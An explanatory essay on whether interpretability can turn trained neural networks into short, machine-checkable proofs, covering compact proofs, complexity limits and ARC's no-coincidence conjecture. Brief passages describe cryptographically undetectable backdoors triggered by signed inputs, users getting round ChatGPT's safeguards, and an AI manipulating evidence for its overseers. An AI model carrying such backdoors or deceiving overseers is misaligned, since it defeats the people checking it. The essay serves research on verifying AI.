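# Can interpretability compress a neural network into a short, checkable proof of how it works?

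## The hope of turning a trained network into a short proof

A neural network is a computer program that runs on a large collection of numbers chosen by an automatic training procedure. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but not the method the finished network uses to turn an input into an output, and for the most part nobody knows what that method is. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work it out by looking inside the network. It produces *mechanistic explanations*, which describe what algorithm the network's numbers carry out, and how.

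Some researchers want a single procedure that could take any trained network and return a short explanation of its computation, with a machine-checkable proof, without requiring new human ingenuity for each model. Nobody has such a procedure, which is called a *general compressor* here. The hope for one rests on the belief that networks can be described in a way people can understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies this as the guiding belief of the whole field, and notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of such a description.

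### Where the idea came from

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) gave an early and unusually blunt statement of the goal in their manifesto, *Provably safe systems*. They argued that interpretability was opening up the black box, and that the contents could then be "distilled into formal representations that can be reasoned about". They wanted proof because an AI system cleverer than its overseers might manipulate evidence, or find the one hole that every test missed, but it cannot do what is provably impossible. They also appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof, so if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, some way to violate it must exist. Even if all of this is right, a practical problem remains because the theorem puts no limit on how long the proof is.

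A year later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a wider programme with three components. For a self-driving car, a *world model* would describe how vehicles and pedestrians move, a *specification* would rule out collisions, and a *verifier* would produce a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a crash. Taking networks apart has only a small role. The paper mentions it as one way to get verifiable code out of a trained model, but the programme can also use an opaque network, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are acceptable.

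The third source is interpretability research. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed turning explanations of specific networks into proofs about how well those networks perform. Gross told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the project began as a wish for proofs and gradually shifted towards using proofs to measure the quality of explanations. Automation was part of the motive. If increasingly capable AI systems are going to do the interpreting, their work has to be graded, and a strong optimizer will find ways to score well on a loose grade without explaining anything. Gross's example was OpenAI's early work in which one language model labeled the neurons of another, where it is hard to say how far to trust the labels. A proof is much harder to fake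 because it is either valid or invalid, and both its length and the strength of the statement it establishes can be expressed as numbers.

Some researchers in the field don't aim for complete understanding. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the "ambitious" researchers who do with "pragmatic" ones, who work on practical test problems in today's models to help make powerful future models safe. The pragmatic researchers argue that research can do a lot for that aim without a full account. Gao (2025), in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, defends the ambitious side but concedes that full understanding might turn out to be impossible.

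### What is inside a network

A network's stored numbers are its *weights*, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers it computes on the way from input to output are its *activations*, which depend on the input. For example, an artificial neuron that computes 2x − y + 1 has weights 2, −1 and 1. If x = 3 and y = 4, its activation is 3.

A chain of such steps would be equivalent to a single step of the same kind, so designers put a *nonlinearity*, a bend in the function, between them. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. With x = 1 and y = 5, the neuron above computes −2 and passes on 0.

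Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer handles its input as a row of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in toy cases, whole numbers) and keeps a list of activations for each position in the row. Layer after layer reads these lists and adds something to them. Two kinds of component do the work:

- An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a share for every position it can draw on, with the shares adding up to one, and brings over a blend of what it finds there. Suppose a small transformer has to output the largest of 7, 41, 12 and 30. A head at the last position that gives a share of 0.97 to the 41 has nearly done the job, since what it copies is almost entirely "41".
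- An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the activations h by one table of weights, applies the nonlinearity σ, and multiplies by another table: W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Such a layer might turn the activations for "Eiffel Tower" into activations that make "Paris" a likelier next word.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to explain a network in terms of its neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, directions in the activations that each stand for one concept. If a model has a feature for "financial institution", the activations at the word "bank" should point along that direction in a sentence about loans but not in one about rivers.

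A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find features. It converts the activations h into a longer list z, where each entry is a candidate feature and nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z with a decoder D. Training makes ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small on average. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. With 32 activations and an eightfold expansion, z has 256 entries, of which perhaps five are non-zero for a given input.

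A *circuit* is the part of the network that researchers think produces some behaviour, drawn as a graph of components and their connections. The head that attends to 41 and the step that turns the copied 41 into an output would together form a very small circuit.

### Why finding a proof is hard and checking it is easy

A *specification* is the precise statement about the network that somebody wants to prove, and a proof covers only what the specification states. For the toy transformer, it might be that over all lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, the network outputs the largest at least 90% of the time. Gross and colleagues use a general template in which the average score on a stated distribution of inputs is at least some number b. Many things people want from AI don't fit such a template yet. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the wish that a chatbot never give harmful advice, where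 "harmful" has disputed edge cases and depends on many facts about the world.

A *formal proof* is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, we can prove that two even numbers have an even sum by writing them as 2m and 2n, rewriting 2m + 2n as 2(m + n), and applying the definition of "even". The formal version names the rule used at every step. A *proof checker* is a program that confirms that each rule applies. Tegmark and Omohundro point to the checker for a system called Metamath, which takes about 300 lines of Python.

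A proof about one network, in the style of Gross and colleagues, has a general part and a specific part. The general part is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, a short program outputs a true lower bound on the accuracy of the network with those weights. The specific part is the record of running that program on the actual weights. For networks of any size, the record is by far the longer part.

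Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. Checking a candidate takes only one pass. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Tegmark and Omohundro add that splitting a proof into parts can shrink the search enormously. For example, there are about a trillion candidates for a proof of 40 binary symbols, but only about two million if the proof splits into two independent halves of 20.

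This asymmetry makes it conceivable to let an untrusted AI system write the proofs. As Dalrymple and colleagues observe, people would not have to understand the network or the proof, only the checker. Each step takes little computation to check, but the Metamath checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, so a proof with a quadrillion steps needs roughly a quadrillion steps of checking. The *brute-force proof*, which runs the network on every input in question and records the results, is always available and needs no insight. For a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴ runs, about 16.8 million, and every further number in the list multiplies the total by 64.

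### Four tests for a general compressor

The goal as stated bundles together several demands, and it helps to pull them apart:

1. The method is general. It works on networks its designers have not seen, without a fresh human insight for each.
2. Its output is sound. It never certifies a false statement.
3. Its output is much shorter than the brute-force proof.
4. A person can follow it.

Existing methods tend to do well on some of these and badly on others. Ordinary testing, for example, works on any network, takes little compute, and gives a result anyone can read, though the result doesn't explain how the network works. If the toy transformer makes no mistakes on 10,000 random lists, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.03%. That still leaves room for some 5,000 bad lists among the 16.8 million, and they may be exactly the ones somebody cares about. Testing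 does worse on real systems. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also cite work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who lacks the trigger. So testing fails on soundness, at least for any specification that covers every input.

An informal circuit diagram has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In 2022 researchers published a circuit for a simple language-model behaviour, continuing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person can follow the diagram with effort, and it is far shorter than a list of all such sentences. But as Gao points out, it includes more than two dozen whole attention heads and doesn't try to explain the MLP layers. Nor does it establish that the omitted parts are unimportant.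 Gross told Filan that many diagrams built from sparse-autoencoder features also show which features connect to which, but not how to compute one from another. Such a diagram can't yet be run, let alone used to prove things.

Suppose an AI system produces a proof of ten million steps about a network whose brute-force proof would take a quadrillion, and the checker accepts it. The proof is sound and a hundred million times shorter than brute force. If the same system can do this for other networks, the method is also general. But no one will learn how the network works by reading ten million steps. Dalrymple and colleagues make this distinction in their scale of verifiers. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds that the proof is concise enough for people to read, understand and check. They consider level 9 sufficient for safety alone. When Filan worried that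 a reader might finish such a proof without understanding the network, Gross answered that a sufficiently compact proof would at least show that an explanation exists, and that the remaining problem would be to translate it.

People disagree about whether the fourth test is compatible with the first. One commenter on Gao's essay objected that AI systems inherit more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold. The commenter argued that asking one question at a time doesn't obviously help, because a reliable answer still needs an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. A machine-checked proof would meet part of this objection, since the checker would rule out such structure and a person would only have to follow the main argument. It would not help if the main argument were itself too long to follow.

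### A proof, a program or an explanation

People who talk about "compressing" a network into something verifiable can mean quite different end products, and the guarantees differ accordingly.

One is a proof about the network itself, with its trained weights unchanged. Gross and colleagues work on this kind of proof, and the definition of a general compressor requires it.

Tegmark and Omohundro mostly wanted instead to replace the network with a readable program. They judged the insides of language models far too messy for easy formal verification, and argued that neural networks are powerful because of how well they learn, not how they run. They therefore proposed letting the network discover an algorithm, extracting it, and deploying it as ordinary verified code. One exercise they suggested is to train a network on unsorted lists paired with sorted ones, then automatically recover whatever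 sorting algorithm it has found. Tegmark (2025) restates the plan in *Provably Safe AI*, with a human writing the specification, an AI system writing both the code and the proof, and a small checker confirming the result. Gross similarly told Filan that for guarantees in high-stakes settings, it makes more sense to prove things about code that an AI system writes than about the AI system itself.

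However, a proof about the program applies to the network only if somebody also proves that the two agree. The extracted sorting program might be correct while the network it came from mishandles lists with repeated entries. The proof would still be enough for anyone who deploys the program instead of the network.

An informal explanation, the third possible product, comes with no guarantee but can still be very useful. Gao compares it to a software debugger, which can show a programmer all at once that several assumptions were wrong, while print statements would reveal the same information a few bits at a time. An informal explanation can also help build a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes in the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. If the verifier is sound, a mistaken explanation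 can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

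## What is being compressed and how its length is measured

Compressing a network can mean shortening its description or its *computational trace*. The longest description is the full list of weights, and the trace is the record of all the arithmetic the network performs on every input in question. The toy transformer that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers has 8,320 weights. Its trace covers 16.8 million runs, or roughly 140 billion operations if each run takes about one operation per weight. A compact proof shortens the trace, but a network with a short description doesn't necessarily have a compact proof.

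### Short descriptions and short traces

Suppose a network always finds the largest number. Then "it computes the maximum" describes its behaviour completely in four words. As Gross pointed out to Filan, this description leaves out how the network finds the maximum. It also doesn't shorten the trace, because checking the description without further knowledge of the weights still takes all 16.8 million runs.

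Ordinary programs have the same two lengths. A two-line loop that adds 1 to a counter a trillion times has a trillion-step trace. Someone who proves that n additions of 1 always give n can skip nearly all of those steps, but the proof doesn't shorten the program.

A network with a longer description can also have a shorter trace. Gross's example was to make a network's hidden layer many times wider and train it so that only a few neurons are active on any input. The new network has more weights, but each run may take much less work. *Mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks, already work somewhat like this. Gross mentioned one of them, DeepSeek-V3, which has 600 to 700 billion weights. Even a brute-force proof about it would be about as long as one for an ordinary model with 40 billion weights.

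In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq considered it premature to worry about how an explanation's length trades off against its precision when nobody knows how anything like GPT-4 can talk at all. Bushnaq's analogy was a 17th-century scholar who sees a Toyota Corolla and wants to know how a combustion engine works, not to get a list of every plate and cable. For language models, Bushnaq wanted a sketch of Python code that a person could write by hand and that would be able to talk.

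Someone who had worked on the compact-proofs paper replied that this was the wrong length, because a parts list corresponds to the weights and the right starting point is the trace of the network running on all its training data. For the car, that would be a frame-by-frame description of everything moving. A scholar who accepted that sparks can jump between metal plates and that burning gasoline expands could follow the description and would eventually believe that the car can move. The remaining problem would be holding it all in mind at once. For networks, the accepted facts are additions and multiplications, so the long explanation already exists and the work is to shorten it.

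The reply seems right about which length corresponds to understanding, but Bushnaq also wanted less than a full account. In another post, Bushnaq guessed that much of GPT-4's weights hold memorized facts and common word sequences, and that researchers could mostly ignore these after studying a few examples. A proof about accuracy has to cover them, because each memorized fact the model uses affects its score. So researchers could solve the puzzle Bushnaq cares about and still have a proof almost as long as the brute-force one.

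Bushnaq isn't against measuring length as such, and co-wrote a paper on minimizing "mechanistic description length" by splitting a network's weights into components. Filan (2025) covers the paper in a later interview, *41*. Gross rates the method highly by the standard of compact proofs because it tries to interpret the whole network on the whole dataset.

### From an explanation to a bound

In symbols, the kind of claim that Gross and colleagues set out to prove is

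E₍ₗ,ₜ₎∼D [ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

where M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer, D is the distribution of inputs with their answers, f is a score and b is the bound. In the toy task, every list is equally likely and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the left-hand side is simply the accuracy. They write it as s̄. In the general part of the proof, a program C turns any weights for this architecture into a number, and an argument Q establishes that C(M′) is never higher than the true expected score of a network M′. The specific part is the trace of running C on the actual weights, which returns b.

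The researchers use their understanding of the network to design C. If they believe the network attends to the largest number and copies it, they might have C calculate how much attention the largest number is sure to get, and count only the lists where that is enough to determine the output. Because Q holds for all weights, a mistaken belief can only weaken the bound.

C usually splits the inputs into cases, finds a worst-case score for each, and averages the scores, weighted by each case's probability. Someone who worries about rare inputs can therefore give them a higher probability and keep the rest of the proof, though Gross warned Filan that the bound might get much worse.

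Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the computation needed to run C, since Q is negligible by comparison. They count floating-point operations and work out how the count grows with the size of the model and its inputs. They include only the work of checking the proof, not the work of finding it, even if that took months of studying the network. If C factorizes a matrix, they count only the operations that confirm the factors are valid and multiply back to the original.

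Gross and colleagues also require a proof language in which checking time is proportional to the length of the proof. In some languages, one written step can stand for a long calculation that the checker has to carry out, so a proof of a few lines could require running a trillion-step loop. For those languages, they would count the steps the checker takes instead.

*Tightness*, b/s̄, measures the quality of the bound. If a network is right on 98% of lists and the proof establishes that it is right on at least 49%, the tightness is one half.

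These proofs are not yet fully formal. Q is an argument on paper, although Gross says it could be done in a proof assistant. Q also concerns exact real numbers, while computers round. A complete proof would have to bound the rounding error in C and in the network, and would establish b − ε − ε′ instead of b. Gross and colleagues expect existing techniques to be enough for this, but left it for later work.

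### The line that needs no understanding

A graph can show proof length on the horizontal axis and proved accuracy on the vertical axis. The null proof is at the bottom left because it runs nothing and establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%. The brute-force proof is at the top right and gives the exact accuracy.

One can reach any point on the straight line between these two points without insight into the network, by running it on some of the inputs and assuming that it fails on all the rest. For the toy transformer, four million correct answers prove an accuracy of at least 24%, and eight million prove at least 48%. The search for inputs doesn't count toward the proof's length, so one can choose only inputs that the network gets right, and the proven accuracy rises steadily with the number of inputs until it reaches the true accuracy.

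To get above the line, a proof has to establish more accuracy per operation than running the network would. It can replace the network's arithmetic with a calculation that takes fewer operations, or cover many inputs at once. Either way, the researchers need to know something about the network beyond its outputs on particular inputs. Gross gave Filan the example of a language model that treats two capitalizations of a word the same. If a proof can establish this in few operations, one run can cover both. The toy transformer gets its answer by attending to a single token. Knowing this, and treating everything else as error, is enough to stop the proof from growing exponentially with the length of the list.

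For a dataset of N inputs and a network with P weights, brute force takes about N × P operations. Gross's target is about N + P, enough to read the data once and the weights once. With a billion of each, that means two billion operations instead of a billion billion. A proof can be shorter still when a phrase such as "all lists of four numbers from 0 to 63" describes the inputs, because then they don't have to be read one by one.

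By this standard, an explanation of one narrow behaviour has very little value. Gross complained that much interpretability work picks a tiny part of the data and a tiny part of the model, and that running the explanation then takes about as much computation as running the network on those few inputs.

It is harder to say how far above the line a good proof should be. Gross thinks that a proof limited to roughly the compute of one run can do no better than running the network on one input, which proves almost nothing. So there must be some space above the line that no proof can reach. The fair comparison would be with the shortest possible proof of each bound, but nobody knows how long those proofs are.

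Across all the proofs that Gross and colleagues built, those that used more understanding of the network tended to give looser bounds. They explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Among proofs of the same type, a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. But the proofs that used the most understanding were also the shortest, and a shorter account leaves more out unless the network can be compressed without loss.

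### Assuming the worst about everything else

Interpretability researchers usually use *ablation* to test whether an explanation can leave something out. They overwrite the unexplained parts of the network with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and check whether the network still performs well. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a *pessimal*, or worst-case, ablation, which gives the unexplained parts the values that would lower performance most rather than typical ones.

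Suppose attending to the 41 in a list puts the output "41" 10 units ahead of its nearest rival. If the unexplained parts could reduce that lead by at most 6 units, the proof can count the list as correct. If the bound is 12 units instead, the proof has to count the list as a failure, even if the unexplained parts actually change the lead by only 0.1 and the network answers correctly. Lists like this make up the difference between the proved and the true accuracy.

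Repeating this for every list would take as much computation as brute force. Gross and colleagues therefore replace large groups of lists with a few *relaxed inputs*. They construct each relaxed input so that its computed score is never higher than the network's real score on any list it represents. A relaxed input may combine the worst aspects of several lists and match no real one. If the network passes on the relaxed inputs, it passes on every list they represent.

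Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. The explanation has to describe the growth processes and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in minute doses. Gross observed that mechanistic interpretability researchers spend much more time studying the structure that is present than showing that harmful structure is absent.

Gross and colleagues also measure how much of the network a proof leaves to raw computation, which they call *unexplained dimensionality*. They treat every part whose structure the proof doesn't use as a black box, and count the numbers needed to specify what each box does. A box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers counts as 128, because it takes two numbers per token to specify. The brute-force proof treats the whole toy transformer as one box with 64⁴ possible inputs and 64 output scores for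 each, for a total of about 1.07 billion. If the proof instead breaks the network into a few tables that describe how strongly each token attracts attention and how copying it affects the output, the count drops to about 16,000.

Shorter proofs tended to have lower counts, which supports the idea that they reflect more understanding. But the measure is rather coarse. The shortest types of proof all score around 4,000 or 8,000, even though their accuracy bounds vary widely. The count is also meaningless without the accuracy bound, since the null proof contains no black boxes and would score zero.

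### Other measures and how to game them

*Causal scrubbing*, introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of which parts of a network matter for some behaviour. The tester randomizes everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, and the explanation passes if the behaviour persists.

Gross objected, in the conversation with Filan, that the whole network passes perfectly as an explanation of itself. Counting the parts of the explanation doesn't help, because someone can declare a single part that runs the entire network. Filan suggested measuring the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, as in a zip file. But by that measure, the best explanation of a network that computes the maximum perfectly is "it computes the maximum".

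Gross would instead penalize the computation needed to work out what the explanation predicts and to establish that the network matches it. Gross thinks a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing with those penalties added. Causal scrubbing still has some use even though it can be cheated. Filan recalled that when researchers applied it honestly, their explanations held up less well than they had thought.

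The usual measure of simplicity for sparse autoencoders is the number of features active on an input. This favours ever longer lists of features, since a longer list can hold more specialized features, and fewer of those are needed to describe each input. In 2024 Kola Ayonrinde and two co-authors proposed counting bits instead. Naming 5 active features out of 256 takes about 33 bits, and naming 4 out of 65,536 takes about 59. Adding 8 bits for the strength of each active feature brings the totals to 73 and 91, so the description with fewer active features is longer. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, which Ayonrinde also co-wrote, counting bits gave a principled way to choose the length of the list and reduced the tendency of one concept to split into several features.

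But this measures a description of the activations, not of the computation that produces them. A sparse autoencoder can score well even if some of its features represent patterns that hardly affect the network's output. Gross also pointed out that autoencoders trained on separate layers don't explain what happens between the layers, so by themselves they barely shorten the trace.

*Evaluating Explanations* proposes a checklist instead of a single number. It takes criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and being "hard to vary", meaning that small changes make the explanation worse. It rates clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs on a three-level scale. Compact proofs do well overall because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly, but they get only a middle mark for their use of general laws. An optimizer can't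 easily exploit a checklist, but someone has to judge what marks to give and how much each criterion matters.

The checklist shows what is wrong with a raw trace. The trace of a network on one input is a valid mechanistic explanation and a formal proof that f(x) = y, and it is accurate, precise and falsifiable. But it is extremely long, predicts nothing new, and has to be redone for every input.

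Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, return to a single number, this time for the whole network. They represent a network as a wiring diagram of parts, and define its *compositional description length* as

L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation)

where the last term is the cost of explaining to a person what the parts' computations mean. They prove that this total is never lower than the length of the shortest description of the explanation, so a low total guarantees that a short description exists.

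Rewriting the diagram can reduce the total length. For example, a part might contain a 64-by-64 multiplication table with 4,096 entries. Two lists of 64 numbers and an instruction to multiply them can replace the table, using only 128 numbers and slightly more wiring. Other rewrites save space by replacing parts that match familiar concepts with parts that don't. Under the paper's *parsimony criterion*, a rewrite improves the explanation only if it shortens the description of the wiring and parts by at least as much as it lengthens the interpretation.

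The weak point is the term for interpretation effort, which depends on the reader and which nobody can reliably compute. Researchers mostly minimize the other two terms and hope the result is easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues show that this is guaranteed to work if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to whatever people find easier to interpret. Otherwise, an optimizer can find diagrams that are short but unreadable.

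Their measure also counts the length of the description, not the trace, so a loop that runs for a trillion steps still counts as short. They allow the explanation of each part to be off by up to a fixed tolerance. Small errors can build up from part to part, so a hundred explanations that each meet the tolerance could still add up to a poor account of the network.

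## Whether short proofs have to exist

No method can shorten every network, because there are fewer short descriptions than networks. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁺¹ strings of at most n − c bits, so less than a fraction 2¹⁻ᶜ of the n-bit strings can each have their own description at least c bits shorter. The toy transformer's 8,320 weights take up 266,240 bits at 32 bits each, and fewer than one in 500,000 of the possible settings of those bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter.

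Training doesn't choose weights at random, so trained networks may well be among the exceptions. The argument also concerns exact copies of the weights, but a proof rarely needs every bit. It can leave out the last few digits of each weight if it can show that they never change an answer.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No program can compute this for every string. If one could, a program of perhaps a few thousand bits could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A general compressor therefore can't guarantee the shortest description of every network, though it could still find short ones.

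Even the shortest description might not shorten the trace, as with the two-line loop that adds 1 a trillion times. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, discusses the game-playing network AlphaZero in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). AlphaZero learned without a training set, so a tiny program containing the rules of some board games, the training algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all its weights. But running that program means repeating the whole training process.

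### Proving that no input breaks a network

The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. "Does some input make this network break the specification?" is in NP because a bad input is a certificate, and a computer can check it by running the network once.

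For ReLU networks the question is also *NP-complete*, or as hard as any question in NP. Suppose all inputs are 0 or 1. Then ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate, because it is 1 only if x and y are both 1, and 1 − x is a NOT gate. These two gates can build any logic circuit, so a network can check proposed solutions to any logic puzzle. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network output 1. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) shows that deciding whether changing at most k parts of an input can flip a network's answer is NP-complete too.

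A proof that no input breaks the network would certify a "no" answer to the question of whether some input does. The class *coNP* contains the questions for which every "no" has a certificate that is short and quick to check. If every safe network had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Proving it would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some questions with easily checked answers have no fast solution, which ARC still treated as unsettled in mid-2026. If the theorists are right, some safe networks have only extremely long proofs, but that doesn't tell us which ones or whether training ever produces them.

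Replacing the network with a readable program has the same difficulty. Deciding whether two logic circuits agree on every input is coNP-complete. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) proves that this holds even for circuits that never lose information. So a proof that a network always agrees with the program extracted from it could be very long, even if the program is short.

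Exact accuracy is harder still, because it requires counting all the inputs that the network gets right. An approximate bound may be much easier. Most complexity theorists believe that a fast program could generate a fairly small set of inputs on which any network of a given size has nearly its overall accuracy. If someone proved this for a specific program, running a network on that set would prove its accuracy to within, say, 1%. This proof wouldn't require understanding the network, but it would miss rare failures.

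Undecidability does not rule out proofs about a fixed network whose inputs have bounded length, though people sometimes argue that it does. Turing's theorem that no program can always tell whether another will stop concerns programs that may run forever. With finite precision, a fixed network has a finite number of possible bounded-length inputs, so brute force can check them all. Even when inputs vary continuously, a verifier can solve the problem exactly if the network and the specification are piecewise linear, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each ReLU has two linear pieces, so N ReLUs give at most 2ᴺ cases, and the network is linear in each.

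Checking every possible input would take too much computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs of 1,000 tokens. Undecidability becomes relevant if a network can run indefinitely and write to an unlimited memory, as an idealized AI agent might.

### Finding circuits and planted behaviour

A short explanation may exist and still be hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this for multilayer perceptrons. One problem they considered is finding a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input when all other neurons are removed. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard. Some are harder still because the circuit must match the network on every input, and confirming that match can mean solving a coNP problem even if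 someone guesses the right circuit.

The difficulty remains for shallower networks, and many of the problems stay hard even if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest, or a method that is only usually right. But Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known component whose removal would break it. A program can find one by adding components in a fixed order and using binary search to locate an addition that turns a failing circuit into a working one. With a million components, that takes about 20 checks, although each check may take a lot of computation.

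Such a circuit can contain many unnecessary components. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that combines six components with XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component gives the right answer alone, and the other five cancel out. A circuit with five of the six components can be quasi-minimal even though four of the five are unnecessary. A general compressor could keep some unnecessary components, since the goal is a short proof rather than the smallest possible circuit.

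Deliberate concealment is a more serious problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to plant hidden behaviour that nobody can efficiently detect if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In one, the altered network checks whether its input carries a valid digital signature, and misbehaves only if it does. Nobody can feasibly produce such an input without the secret key, so testing won't reveal the behaviour, though someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

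A stronger version of the attack works on some training methods that start from random features. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. Even someone with the full weights and training data can't efficiently tell the altered network from a normal one. Suppose normal networks satisfied a specification that altered ones violated. A fast method that reliably found proofs of this for normal networks would also tell the two kinds apart, so no such method can exist, though short proofs still might.

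This result shows what an attacker can build, but it doesn't establish that ordinary training produces such networks. ARC still plans for the possibility. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs, and someone could scramble a network's weights in the same way. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it forms. A general compressor given only the finished weights would have no such record.

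### Why trained networks might be easier

These hardness results concern the worst cases in large classes of networks. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on the grounds that researchers still know little about the interpretability problems that arise in practice. But trained networks often give correct answers on inputs that weren't in their training data, which suggests they use some structure those inputs share. A table of the right answers to the toy transformer's 16.8 million lists would take about 100 million bits, nearly 400 times as many as its weights take. If the network is right on nearly all the lists, it can't be storing an arbitrary table of answers.

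Structure can make a proof much shorter. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC describes a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. The bottom half is the negation of the top half, and the last gate outputs TRUE if either half does. Someone who notices this can compare the halves gate by gate instead of testing all 256 inputs. For a similar circuit with 80 inputs, the comparison would take about ten times as much work, but there would be about 10²⁴ inputs to test.

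A network that generalizes well may still have no short proof of how it works. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a random-looking string, and a short program can compute it for every input. But nobody knows how to prove exactly how often its output starts with a zero without trying an enormous number of inputs.

Networks also learn facts that have no deeper explanation inside the network. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, asks why GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full answer involves American political history, which is not in the weights. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that ARC now plans to take such facts about the data as given and explain all the computation built on them. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion numbers, which would be far shorter than the trace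 but much too long for a person to read.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, there ought to be an explanation. ARC formulated a precise version of this idea for circuits in 2023 and published it in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

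The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Take a circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let Z(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end this way. If C behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also does, so the chance that none did would be roughly

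(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, we would expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10^455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of the size ARC suggests, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by luck.

Some circuits do have it, though. If a circuit flips every bit, n zeros at the end always become n ones. The conjecture is that there is always some such structure, and that a short string can point it out. Formally, there is a polynomial-time program V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice a, such that:

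- for every C with property Z, some a of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, a) = 1
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such a exists.

V can accept circuits that lack property Z, so it is not a proof checker. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. About 37% of such circuits would have property Z by chance. V has to accept all of those, and if nothing else distinguishes them from the other 63%, it will accept the others too. So even if the conjecture is true, V would only support heuristic explanations, not sound proofs.

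If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The connection is that any logic puzzle can be turned into a circuit that leaves the last n bits of its input unchanged if the first n bits solve the puzzle, and flips them otherwise. This circuit has property Z exactly when the puzzle has no solution. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers said they believe NP ≠ coNP but still find the 99% version plausible, because V only has to detect that a circuit isn't random in some relevant way. They acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

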